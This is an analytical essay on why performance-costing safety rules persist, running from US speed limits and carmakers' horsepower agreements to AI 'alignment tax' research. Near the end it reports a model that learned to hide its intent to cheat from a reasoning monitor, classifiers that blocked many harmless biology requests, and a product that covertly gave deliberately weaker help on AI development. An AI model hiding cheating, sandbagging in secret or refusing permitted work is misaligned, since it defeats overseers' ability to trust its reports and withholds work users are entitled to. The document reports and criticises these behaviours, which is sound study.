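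Hypocrisy explains only part of the gap between polls and traffic counts. Most drivers thought 60 mph was close enough to 55, and only about 18 percent wanted police to ticket drivers as soon as they passed the limit. Polls also count each person once, while someone who drives 30,000 miles a year appears in traffic as often as fifteen people who drive 2,000. Support for the limit was 89 percent among people who drove less than 2,000 miles a year and 54 percent among those who drove more than 30,000.

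The heaviest drivers also felt more strongly, with about 20 percent strongly opposed to the limit, compared with 4 percent of the lightest drivers. The Gallup question could not show this difference because it covered only whether people favoured the limit. The limit made little difference to most supporters' daily lives, but some opponents lost hours every week, so a politician could gain more by pleasing the minority than the polls suggested.

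### Token fines and the threat to highway funds

Many states disliked having to enforce the 55 mph limit, and several made the penalties trivial. Nevada, where the maximum fine had once been $500, charged a $5 "energy-wasting" fee for speeds up to 70 mph, or $15 with court costs. Arizona charged $15 for driving between 56 and 65 mph. Oklahoma and South Dakota kept such violations off the public record, so insurers could not use them to raise a driver's premiums. Most of the states that weakened their penalties were in the West or on the Plains, where people drove long distances on empty roads, but Iowa and Kentucky also did.

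The small fines seem to have expressed opposition more than they changed behaviour. In 1983, 73 percent of traffic on rural interstates exceeded 55 mph in both the states with the lowest penalties and those with the highest. Police in the low-penalty states also wrote about twice as many tickets per mile driven. Few drivers knew what the fine was, and in a 1977 poll 23 percent of Californians admitted they had no idea.

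The federal government could respond only by threatening to withhold highway money. Under the 1975 law, it could refuse to approve any new federal highway project in a state that did not certify that it was enforcing the speed limit. State officials told GAO they did not expect this to happen, because it would put too many people out of work. GAO thought that carrying out the threat could also defeat the law's purpose by delaying the construction of safer roads. Yet the states still resented the threat. GAO recommended a more flexible system, and in 1978 Congress introduced smaller penalties for states where too many drivers were speeding.

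By 1986, the government was preparing to use those penalties. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted the limit repealed, reported that the Department of Transportation planned to withhold $5.1 million from Arizona and $1.9 million from Vermont. It also reported that Nevada was challenging the limit in court, eleven western governors had petitioned Congress for repeal, and President Ronald Reagan now supported them. The two planned penalties were small, but Heritage wrote that many states had done little to fight the limit because they could lose some or all of their federal highway funds.

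Oil had also become cheap, at about $13 a barrel. At that price, even the fuel savings estimated by the Transportation Research Board were worth only about $790 million a year, while the Heritage Foundation valued drivers' lost time at $3.65 billion. This comparison leaves out the lives saved, which had become the main argument for the limit. Heritage observed that politicians who opposed the limit had risked seeming to favour more road deaths.

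In 1987 Congress let states allow 65 mph on rural interstates. The change was part of a large highway bill, which Reagan vetoed even though he wanted a higher limit, and Congress overrode the veto. Congress chose the roads where drivers lost the most time for each life saved, and kept the national limit on the rest. By 1995 Republicans controlled both houses and wanted to return powers to the states. They ended the national limit in another highway bill, which President Bill Clinton signed that November.

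These votes were easier because Congress had tied the 55 mph limit to federal highway funding, and it had to pass a new highway bill every few years. Opponents could attach a change to a bill that most members wanted for other reasons. The emissions standards were part of the Clean Air Act, which Congress reopened less often.

### Why European limiters met less resistance

Truck and bus drivers are a small part of the electorate, and the limiter slows car drivers only when they are stuck behind a truck. Many large hauliers did not mind the cap. Small operators had more to lose, but they would have had to persuade the European Commission to propose a change and then win over national governments and the European Parliament.

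American truckers could resist speed limiters more easily than European operators because the US rules were still only proposals when agencies withdrew them in 2025. By 2013, European operators already had trucks, schedules and contracts that assumed a top speed of 90 km/h, so repeal would have meant another change.

### Two American rules that ended quickly

In the early 1970s, California required owners of some older cars to fit pollution controls. The main programme aimed to reduce nitrogen oxides from cars of the 1966 to 1970 model years. One common device changed the timing of the spark, much as carmakers were doing in new engines. Many owners objected to having to pay for a part that could make their car run worse. The legislature abandoned most of the programme within a few years, while California's standards for new cars stayed in force and became stricter.

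The other rule applied only to new cars. Many 1974 models had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. It did not slow the car, and anyone willing to wear a belt lost only a few seconds. Even so, Congress ended the requirement after little more than a year. The Transportation Research Board cites the repeal as an example of how quickly lawmakers may overturn an unpopular law.

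### Speed cuts since 2011

Later governments have also lowered speed limits, some to save fuel and one to reduce pollution. Spain cut its motorway limit from 120 to 110 km/h in March 2011 to save fuel and restored the higher limit about four months later, in July, according to Car-Revs-Daily's *EU Urges 110 km/h on Motorways to Save Fuel*. The American limit, by contrast, stayed in force for more than a decade after the emergency that prompted it had ended.

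In March 2020 the Netherlands lowered its daytime motorway limit from as much as 130 km/h to 100 km/h to reduce nitrogen pollution, because a court ruling had held up building permits near protected nature areas. In 2025 a new government restored 130 km/h on a few stretches but kept the daytime limit at 100 km/h on most of the network. Some parties disliked the limit, but removing it everywhere would have made the nitrogen problem worse.

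A new oil emergency began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes. On 12 March Pakistan cut its motorway speed limits to 100 km/h for cars and 90 km/h for heavy vehicles to save fuel (Arab News, *Pakistan cuts speed limits on motorways, highways to conserve fuel amid*, 2026). The police said they were acting on the prime minister's instructions (Dawn, *Speed limits on motorways and national highways reduced amid govt's austerity drive*, 2026).

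Few other governments lowered speed limits in the first weeks. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Iran war analysis*, counted 185 measures by 60 governments up to early April. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes, but Gabbatiss mentions only one speed cut, in Pakistan. The European Commission recommended lower limits but left the decision to member states. Britain had plans to cut limits by up to 10 mph if the shortage got worse, according to Carscoops.

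The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that driving 10 km/h slower on highways would reduce a driver's oil use by 5 to 10 percent, and that lower speed limits could reduce oil use by a country's private cars by 1 to 6 percent. Fuel tax cuts increase oil use by making fuel cheaper. Most governments still chose to protect drivers from high prices, perhaps because voters notice lower fuel prices and resent slower journeys.

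### Four explanations for what lasted

A rule might last because people don't notice the lost performance, because it exempts products they already own, because engineers can restore the performance, or because the original problem persists. Each explanation fits some of these rules.

| Rule | Whom it affected | Products covered | Could engineers restore the loss? | Did the original problem persist? | Outcome |
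|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions standards | Most new-car buyers | New | Yes | Yes | Delayed, then kept |
| 55 mph limit | Most drivers | All in use | No | Fuel shortage ended | Relaxed after 13 years, then repealed |
| EU limiters | Truck and bus drivers | New and some in use | No | Yes | Kept |
| California retrofit | Owners of older cars | In use | Not easily | Yes | Mostly abandoned |
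| Seat-belt interlock | Most new-car buyers | New | No | Yes | Ended quickly |
| Dutch daytime limit | Most motorway drivers | All in use | No | Yes | Mostly kept |

Drivers easily noticed the 55 mph limit and the interlock, and both ended. Truck drivers also notice their speed limiters whenever they try to overtake, but limiters have lasted. The number of voters who notice a loss may matter more than how noticeable it is. Emissions standards affected millions of voters, but few could compare their new car with an identical one without controls.

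California provides the best evidence that restrictions are less likely to last when they apply to products people already own. In the same years, it kept its rules for new cars and gave up its rules for older ones. An owner who had a device fitted could compare the car's performance before and after. The interlock and the limiters don't fit this explanation, though. Congress ended the interlock even though it applied only to new cars, and Europe kept its limiters even though owners had to fit them to trucks bought as early as 1988.

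Technology clearly helped the emissions standards last, since by the 1980s a car could meet them and still run well. Engineers had no similar way to shorten a trip driven at the 55 mph limit. Yet Europe's rule requiring speed limiters on trucks survived, even though a truck with a limiter can't go faster on a level road either. Hauliers saved fuel and tyres, which may have made up for some of the lost speed.

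The 55 mph limit stayed unchanged for 13 years after the embargo, so the end of an emergency is not enough by itself to end a rule. Supporters had found another reason to keep the limit. But the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s probably made it easier to relax. Spain dropped its own limit within months. The Dutch limit has mostly remained in place, as has the pollution problem that prompted it. The interlock, however, did not last, even though road deaths continued after 1974.

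Six rules are too few to separate four explanations, especially when the rules also differ in who had the power to repeal them. The emissions standards and the 55 mph limit have the fullest records, but they differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which difference decided the outcome.

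## Models of competition: when a loss shared by all is easier to bear

A loss of performance can be easier to accept when competitors suffer it too. The best-known example, from ice hockey, appears in the economist Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, and Newsweek asked other players why they still didn't wear helmets. They mentioned vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't", but that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever people said, but Schelling noted that anyone who watched the Bruins on television knew he hadn't.

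Taipei Times (2005) adds that players voting in secret almost always favoured a helmet rule. The newspaper gives no vote counts, but the players' explanations make the claim believable. If helmets make every player slightly slower, no team gains an advantage, because winning depends on how players perform relative to their opponents.

### One firm's loss

A small model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm's product an amount of performance d, and that the firm's loss is

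loss = a × d + b × d × s

where a is the weight buyers put on absolute performance, b is the weight they put on relative performance, and s is the share of rivals who don't adopt the measure. The table uses a = 1, b = 4 and d = 10, which are made-up numbers.

| Who adopts the measure | s | Absolute loss | Relative loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Three-quarters of rivals | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
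| Everyone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A universal rule removes four-fifths of the loss, but if the rule fails to cover a quarter of rivals, the remaining loss doubles. This benefit depends on b being large. If buyers care only about absolute performance, b is zero and the firm loses 10 whatever its rivals do. For example, an engine that stumbled in 1973 annoyed its driver even if other cars stumbled too. For a haulier that competes on delivery times, the loss is mostly relative, which may be one reason the American Trucking Associations asked for a speed cap on every heavy truck.

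Sharing the loss doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. A firm that secretly breaks a universal rule recovers the 10 it gave up and gets ahead of every rival. If buyers reward a firm for being ahead as much as they penalize it for being behind, that lead is worth 40. The firm gains 50 by cheating, the same amount it would have lost by following the rule alone.

Schelling also asked how many people must join a voluntary agreement before its members are better off than if nobody had joined, and called this number k. Suppose restraint by the whole industry is worth 30 to each firm, perhaps because it heads off a harsher law, and restraint by a share c of the industry is worth 30c. Each member's net gain is then

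30c − (10 + 40 × (1 − c)) = 70c − 50

This is positive only if more than about 71 percent of the industry joins. Even then, each member would do better by leaving while the others stayed. In this model the advantage of leaving is always 50, but Schelling drew cases where it grows as more people join and others where it shrinks.

The model probably understates the harm from a single aggressive outsider. It assumes that one uncommitted rival out of four does a quarter of the harm that four would, but that rival might take most of the sales if buyers can all switch to the fastest product.

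### Japan's 280-horsepower ceiling

Japan's carmakers tried sharing a loss of performance without a law requiring it. In the mid-1970s, Japan's police and government were worried about street gangs that raced cars and motorcycles. The carmakers' trade association suggested that all new Japanese cars cut off their fuel at 180 km/h, according to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008).

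A limit on engine power followed in 1989. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* reports that road deaths had exceeded 10,000 in 1988 and that the association asked companies to stop at about 280 horsepower. The limit was in metric horsepower (276 by the American measure) and matched the most powerful car Nissan was about to sell, which Nissan's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* lists at 280 when it went on sale in July 1989. Car and Driver, quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*, says the main aim was to prevent a horsepower war in a country where the highest speed limit was 62 mph.

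These were good conditions for an agreement. A driver who can't legally exceed 62 mph gets little use from a 400-horsepower engine, so much of the engine's value to its maker comes from advertising more power than a rival. In the model's terms, *a* was small and *b* was large.

The companies respected the ceiling mainly in their advertising. Nissan advertised the Skyline GT-R at 280 horsepower, but it produced about 320, according to The News Wheel. Subaru openly exceeded the limit with the limited-edition Impreza S201, at 296 horsepower, according to Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained*. A maker could understate an engine's power and still appear to keep its promise, because rivals could easily check the advertised figure but had to test the engine to know its real power.

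The agreement ended in 2004. Foreign companies had never joined, and they were selling much more powerful cars in Japan. *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end* (go go go, 2004), a car forum post summarising a Japanese newspaper report, adds that Japanese companies already sold more powerful versions abroad and found it wasteful to build to two standards. The post is a weak source, but The News Wheel also describes foreign competition as a reason for growing dissent.

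In July Itaru Koeda of the trade association called for an end to the ceiling, saying the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. His claim conflicts with most of the evidence from changes in American speed limits, and he spoke for companies that wanted to sell more powerful cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told The Autopian that its research had found that drivers of more powerful vehicles were more likely to speed.

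Honda (2004) announced a 300-horsepower Legend on 7 October. The luxury saloon had a Japanese sales target of only 500 a month, but other makers soon raised their official horsepower figures too.

The horsepower ceiling had lasted fifteen years without any legal penalty for breaking it. Car Throttle says every manufacturer knew the others would follow as soon as one published a figure above the limit. A company that did so could expect only a brief lead before they were all competing on horsepower again. Understating an engine's power gave buyers more performance without provoking that response.

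### Germany's 250 km/h limit

German carmakers agreed to limit their cars' top speed to help prevent a legal speed limit on the autobahn. In 1987 BMW limited its twelve-cylinder 750i to 250 km/h to weaken politicians' case for such a law, according to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*. Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the same limit. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* gives the same motive but traces the agreement to a campaign in the 1970s. The 1987 date seems more reliable because it is tied to a particular car.

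The makers wanted to avoid a general speed limit and have done so, although the limiters may have had little to do with it. DW's *Germany's Autobahn* reports that repeated attempts to introduce a limit have failed, even though more than half of Germans now support one.

Porsche never joined, and by the mid-2000s its six-cylinder, 239-horsepower Boxster could reach 256 km/h and overtake more powerful and expensive cars held to 250. The extra 6 km/h saved drivers almost no time, but it embarrassed companies whose customers had paid for the fastest car on the road. One German executive told the European Rubber Journal that this was ridiculous and that carmakers had to respond to their customers.

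They responded quietly. Mercedes would raise the limit on its AMG performance models to 280 or 300 km/h if the buyer asked. Audi sold a few cars limited to 280 without discussing it publicly, and BMW considered raising the limit on its performance division's cars to as much as 320. Many owners had already replaced the engine chips themselves. Lexus planned to sell cars without limiters but didn't want to be first. "We are waiting for Audi to make the leap," said one executive.

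The agreement weakened but did not quite end. The makers charged their keenest customers for an exemption, while regular BMW and Mercedes cars were to keep the 250 km/h limit. Jalopnik says the agreement shaped German cars for more than four decades.

Both agreements fit the model fairly well, since outsiders put pressure on members and members cheated where cheating was hard to detect or easy to excuse. But nobody measured the losses, and few buyers had much practical use for the performance they gave up. Companies would probably find it much harder to agree to withhold abilities that customers need every day.

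### Sharing the penalty or shrinking it

Of Paul Christiano's two ways of dealing with an alignment tax, getting more developers to accept it reduces s, and improving the technique reduces d. Halving d to 5 would halve every loss in the table, but a firm acting alone would still lose 25. Engineers would have to reduce d from 10 to 2 for that firm to lose as little as it does under the universal rule in the table. If they did, developers would have much less need to coordinate.

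A universal rule can also encourage engineers to reduce the performance penalty, depending on what it requires. Suppose every firm must reach the same level of safety, and one finds a way to do so by giving up 9 units of performance instead of 10. It gains 1 in absolute terms and 4 from being ahead of rivals, the same as if it had been acting alone. General Motors had this kind of incentive when it adopted the catalytic converter for 1975. A rule that caps performance itself, like the 280-horsepower ceiling or the European truck limiter, removes this incentive because no firm can exceed the cap and still comply.

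A rule that permitted only non-agentic AI would have a similar effect, because engineers could not restore the missing ability without breaking the rule.

The penalty may also change as AI improves. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests asking how much investment in safety a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying cheaply, such as fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continual work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects that most technologies will combine the two, and that the investment needed will rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. He guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat more capable than people.

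If d is usually 2 but reaches 10 when safety is hardest, a developer acting alone loses 10 in ordinary times and 50 at the peak. Years of voluntary restraint at a loss of 10 would be weak evidence that the developer would continue at a loss of 50.

Cotton-Barratt's tax is a share of spending, so it resembles the cost of added equipment more than a loss of performance, although for a developer with a fixed budget it might be both. The model assumes that people can tell roughly how much safety is enough. For AI they may not know, and developers could pay the agreed tax in full and still build something dangerous. Early safety research could flatten the peak in the tax, or there might be several peaks.

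### A race with one winner

Competition is harsher when only first place counts. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success.

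Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, and that level is also its chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, which means s ≤ 0.2 ÷ e

If e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5, and if e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger. Letting teams know more about each other's abilities can also increase it, because teams that see a close race have a stronger reason to cut safety.

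A minimum safety level that binds both teams would make disaster much less likely. Suppose a regulator requires both to choose at least 0.5, with e still at 1. The leader can then raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win, which reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 30 percent. If the rule binds only the leader and it chooses 0.5, it loses to a rival that chooses just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent.

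These numbers depend on the winner taking everything. Carmakers in the 1970s could come second and still sell millions of cars, so they risked less by being careful. The danger would also be smaller if safety work slowed teams only slightly, or if the leading team were far enough ahead to take its time.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A minimum standard can also reduce safety, even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on the same product in turn. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Each can add performance and safety, at a cost that rises faster the more it adds. Buyers pay for both, and the companies share the revenue.

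In their simplest example, revenue equals performance plus safety, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and adding an amount x of either quality costs x². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, a standard it already exceeds. The developer can then stop adding safety, because the specialist will have to supply the full 0.4 to sell anything. The developer loses a little revenue but saves more in costs, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

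If the developer does its share, its payoff from safety is half of 0.5, minus 0.25², or 0.1875. If it leaves everything to the specialist, its payoff from safety is half of the regulator's minimum. The developer does better by leaving safety to the specialist once the minimum exceeds 0.375, so any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The table works through several rules for this example. Its payoffs include revenue from performance, which stays the same throughout.

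| Minimum safety required | Added by developer | In finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 from specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 from specialist only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 from developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 from developer, 1.0 in total from specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

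Under the last rule, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. Each company wanted the other to add more safety from the start, but neither could trust the other to do it. The rule solves this problem much as a helmet rule does for hockey players. Laufer and colleagues found that letting the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue did not prevent weak rules from backfiring, and could not match the best results of regulating both companies.

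They proved that some weak rule on the specialist will make the product less safe whenever costs have this general form and both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without a rule. This can happen even when safety makes performance more expensive, which is the case closest to a capability penalty, as long as the effect isn't too strong. If the effect is so strong that the companies would add no safety without a rule, a weak rule can't make the product less safe.

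A regulator can avoid the problem by setting the specialist's minimum above what the market already provides, though a very high minimum might drive the specialist out of the market. Regulating the developer alone never backfires in the model. The result might change if specialists damage safety while adapting a system, a possibility Laufer and colleagues mention but do not model. Their model also has only one developer. A specialist with several to choose from could refuse a system that left it all the safety work, so competition between developers might limit the free-riding.

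## Evidence on capability lost to safety in AI systems

Models of competition assume the size of the performance penalty. Researchers have measured it for some AI systems, mostly by testing the same model before and after safety training. Some market evidence has also been available since June 2026, when Anthropic began selling a model that passed certain requests to a weaker one.

### What counts as a loss

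Safety measures can make an AI system give more wrong answers, refuse some requests, run more slowly, cost more to run, reach customers later, or do less on its own. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, described three kinds of alignment tax. The performance tax is how much worse a model performs than an unaligned version. The development tax is the money, computing and staff time spent on aligning it. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is safe enough to release.

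Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing the safer model needs to do as well as before. A model that must try every task twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent for this case, apparently by counting all four attempts as extra.) The measure doesn't work for refusals, because more computing won't get an answer past a filter that has blocked it.

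*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers how the same losses affect competition. A system can fall behind its rivals on performance, cost or release date, and which of these matters most depends on the situation. If the first project to reach some threshold wins everything, a system that arrives 100 days late loses even if it is twice as capable and half the price. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters.

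Kokotajlo applied this to proposals for AI that deliberately avoids having a large effect on the world. Such a system might be cheap, fairly quick to build and good enough for most commercial work. But it would make a poor adviser to a government in a struggle for power, because such advice is useless unless it has an effect. Kokotajlo called these judgements "hot takes", but they illustrate why a limit on autonomy could make a system only slightly less useful in one market but much less useful in another.

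### The first language models trained to follow instructions

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that the resulting model, InstructGPT, at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss, but not all.

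In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, raters still preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The test scores had not measured what mattered most to users, which was whether the model did what they asked.

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI could later do it in about three because it reused much of the data and code.

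Other early results were more encouraging. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2021 that simple methods, such as giving a model examples of helpful conversation to imitate, did not reduce the performance of large models. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raised test scores, which makes the alignment tax negative. But aligning a model in those years largely meant making it more helpful, which customers wanted anyway. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more likely to conflict with what customers want.

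### Safety training and reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hundreds of words in total, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects this ability. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times.

Huang and colleagues did this separately with two sets of examples. Each example in DirectRefusal, which they built, contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a flat refusal. The examples in SafeChain, which other researchers built, contain long reasoning before each response. Huang and colleagues then tested each version of the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked each version 1,000 harmful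 questions and had another AI model judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

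DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it halved the average score, and the model did worse on all three tests than it had before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. The AIME24 figures are the least reliable because that test has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point drop there means three more wrong answers.

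Two other reasoning models built on the same base model each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal training. The effect of SafeChain training varied more. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or two questions, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

SafeChain reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found no such improvement. They suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style was already familiar.

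*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the further safety examples were from a model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost in training. Its method rewrites existing safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would have written. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 percent with another, and the models stayed about as safe.

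Much of the loss seems to come from how developers train for safety rather than from safety itself, much as the fuel penalty in early 1970s cars depended on how engineers cut emissions. DirectRefusal may have done extra damage by training the model to reason only briefly, which is a disadvantage on a mathematics exam.

The method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) aims to avoid the loss altogether. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for responses that software can check. The paper defines the safety tax as

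safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

when the score falls, and as zero when it stays the same or rises. By this definition, s1.1-32B paid a tax of 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. A definition that counts every gain as zero does have a drawback, though. Averaged over many models, it would show a positive tax even if gains and losses cancelled out.

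Some models have gained from alignment training and others have lost almost nothing, so *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in saying that safety training will "inevitably" cause the tax. Its narrower claim, that the remedies published by then reduced the loss but usually left a little of it, is better supported. In one comparison it cites, the best remedy was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

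None of these experiments measures how much capability the best commercial models lose to safety training. Huang and colleagues added safety training as the last step, with a small dataset, to models of modest size. A company with more data and computing power can train for safety and capability together and discard a version that scores badly. It can also change a model so much between releases that outsiders have no unaligned version to compare it with.

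### Readable reasoning

Developers may also have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that people or other AI systems can check it for signs of cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped writing down its intention to do so.

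Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training a model's reasoning directly, even when such training would make the model more capable or better behaved in the short run.

Melody Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later described a version of this tax that developers can measure as extra computing. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. Customers would find the product slower or more expensive, but just as capable.

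### Giving up autonomy

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design that gives up much more capability. Scientist AI would be a non-agentic system with two main parts. One would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely each possible answer to a question is. The researchers suggested using Scientist AI for research and to block AI agents from taking any action too likely to cause harm.

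No published test appears to compare a working Scientist AI with an agent on the same tasks, so nobody knows how much capability it gives up. The loss would probably be small for answering questions and large for long tasks. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line system in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. A non-agentic system might suggest the same changes, but a person or another program would have to apply and test them.

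Microsoft has proposed a milder limit for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no measurements of its effect on capability. Standard tests might not detect any capability loss unless some of their tasks can be finished only by breaking a rule.

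### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the most capable model it had made generally available. It also gave a small group of approved organisations the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the model's skills in hacking and biology could help attackers do serious damage, so it screened Fable 5's requests with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse.

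When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened when someone seemed to be collecting Fable 5's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic made the classifiers cautious, knowing they would also flag harmless requests. It said they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5.

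The loss was much less even than that average suggests. Most programmers would rarely have noticed the substitution, while a biologist got the older model for nearly all professional work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic imposed a performance tax on some users to avoid a time-to-deployment tax for everyone.

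*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the AI news site deeplearning.ai, collected results from independent testers, who found it hard to say how good Fable 5 was. The testing firm Vals AI scored it once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, at 75.1 and 74.9 percent. But on the hardest set of GPQA science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.2 to 55.6 percent and the ranking from second to 94th.

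If Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions about as accurately as Fable 5 answered the others, the classifiers must have blocked about 40 percent of that test's questions. Customers with the substitute switched on lost little, because the older model could already handle such questions. The lower score applies to developers who connected to Fable 5 directly without switching on the substitute, since they got no answer to the flagged questions.

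The gap between the two models is bigger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which sets AI agents long jobs with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 took over some or all of a task, the pass rate was 17.6 percent. Across all tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent. On the tasks Fable 5 handled alone, GPT-5.5 led by only 1 point, so the safeguards seem to have roughly doubled its lead.

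Anthropic also began keeping business customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. A business with confidential data might have had a similar reason to avoid the model, however well it performed.

### Hidden limits

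The safeguard that drew the most anger made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from researchers and developers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described them as "secret sabotage". Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school found that the model outperformed almost every other public model he had used. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised it but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

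These anecdotes come from people with large audiences and can't show what most customers thought. But the critics objected to the secrecy as well as the lost capability. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and criticized the hidden ones more harshly.

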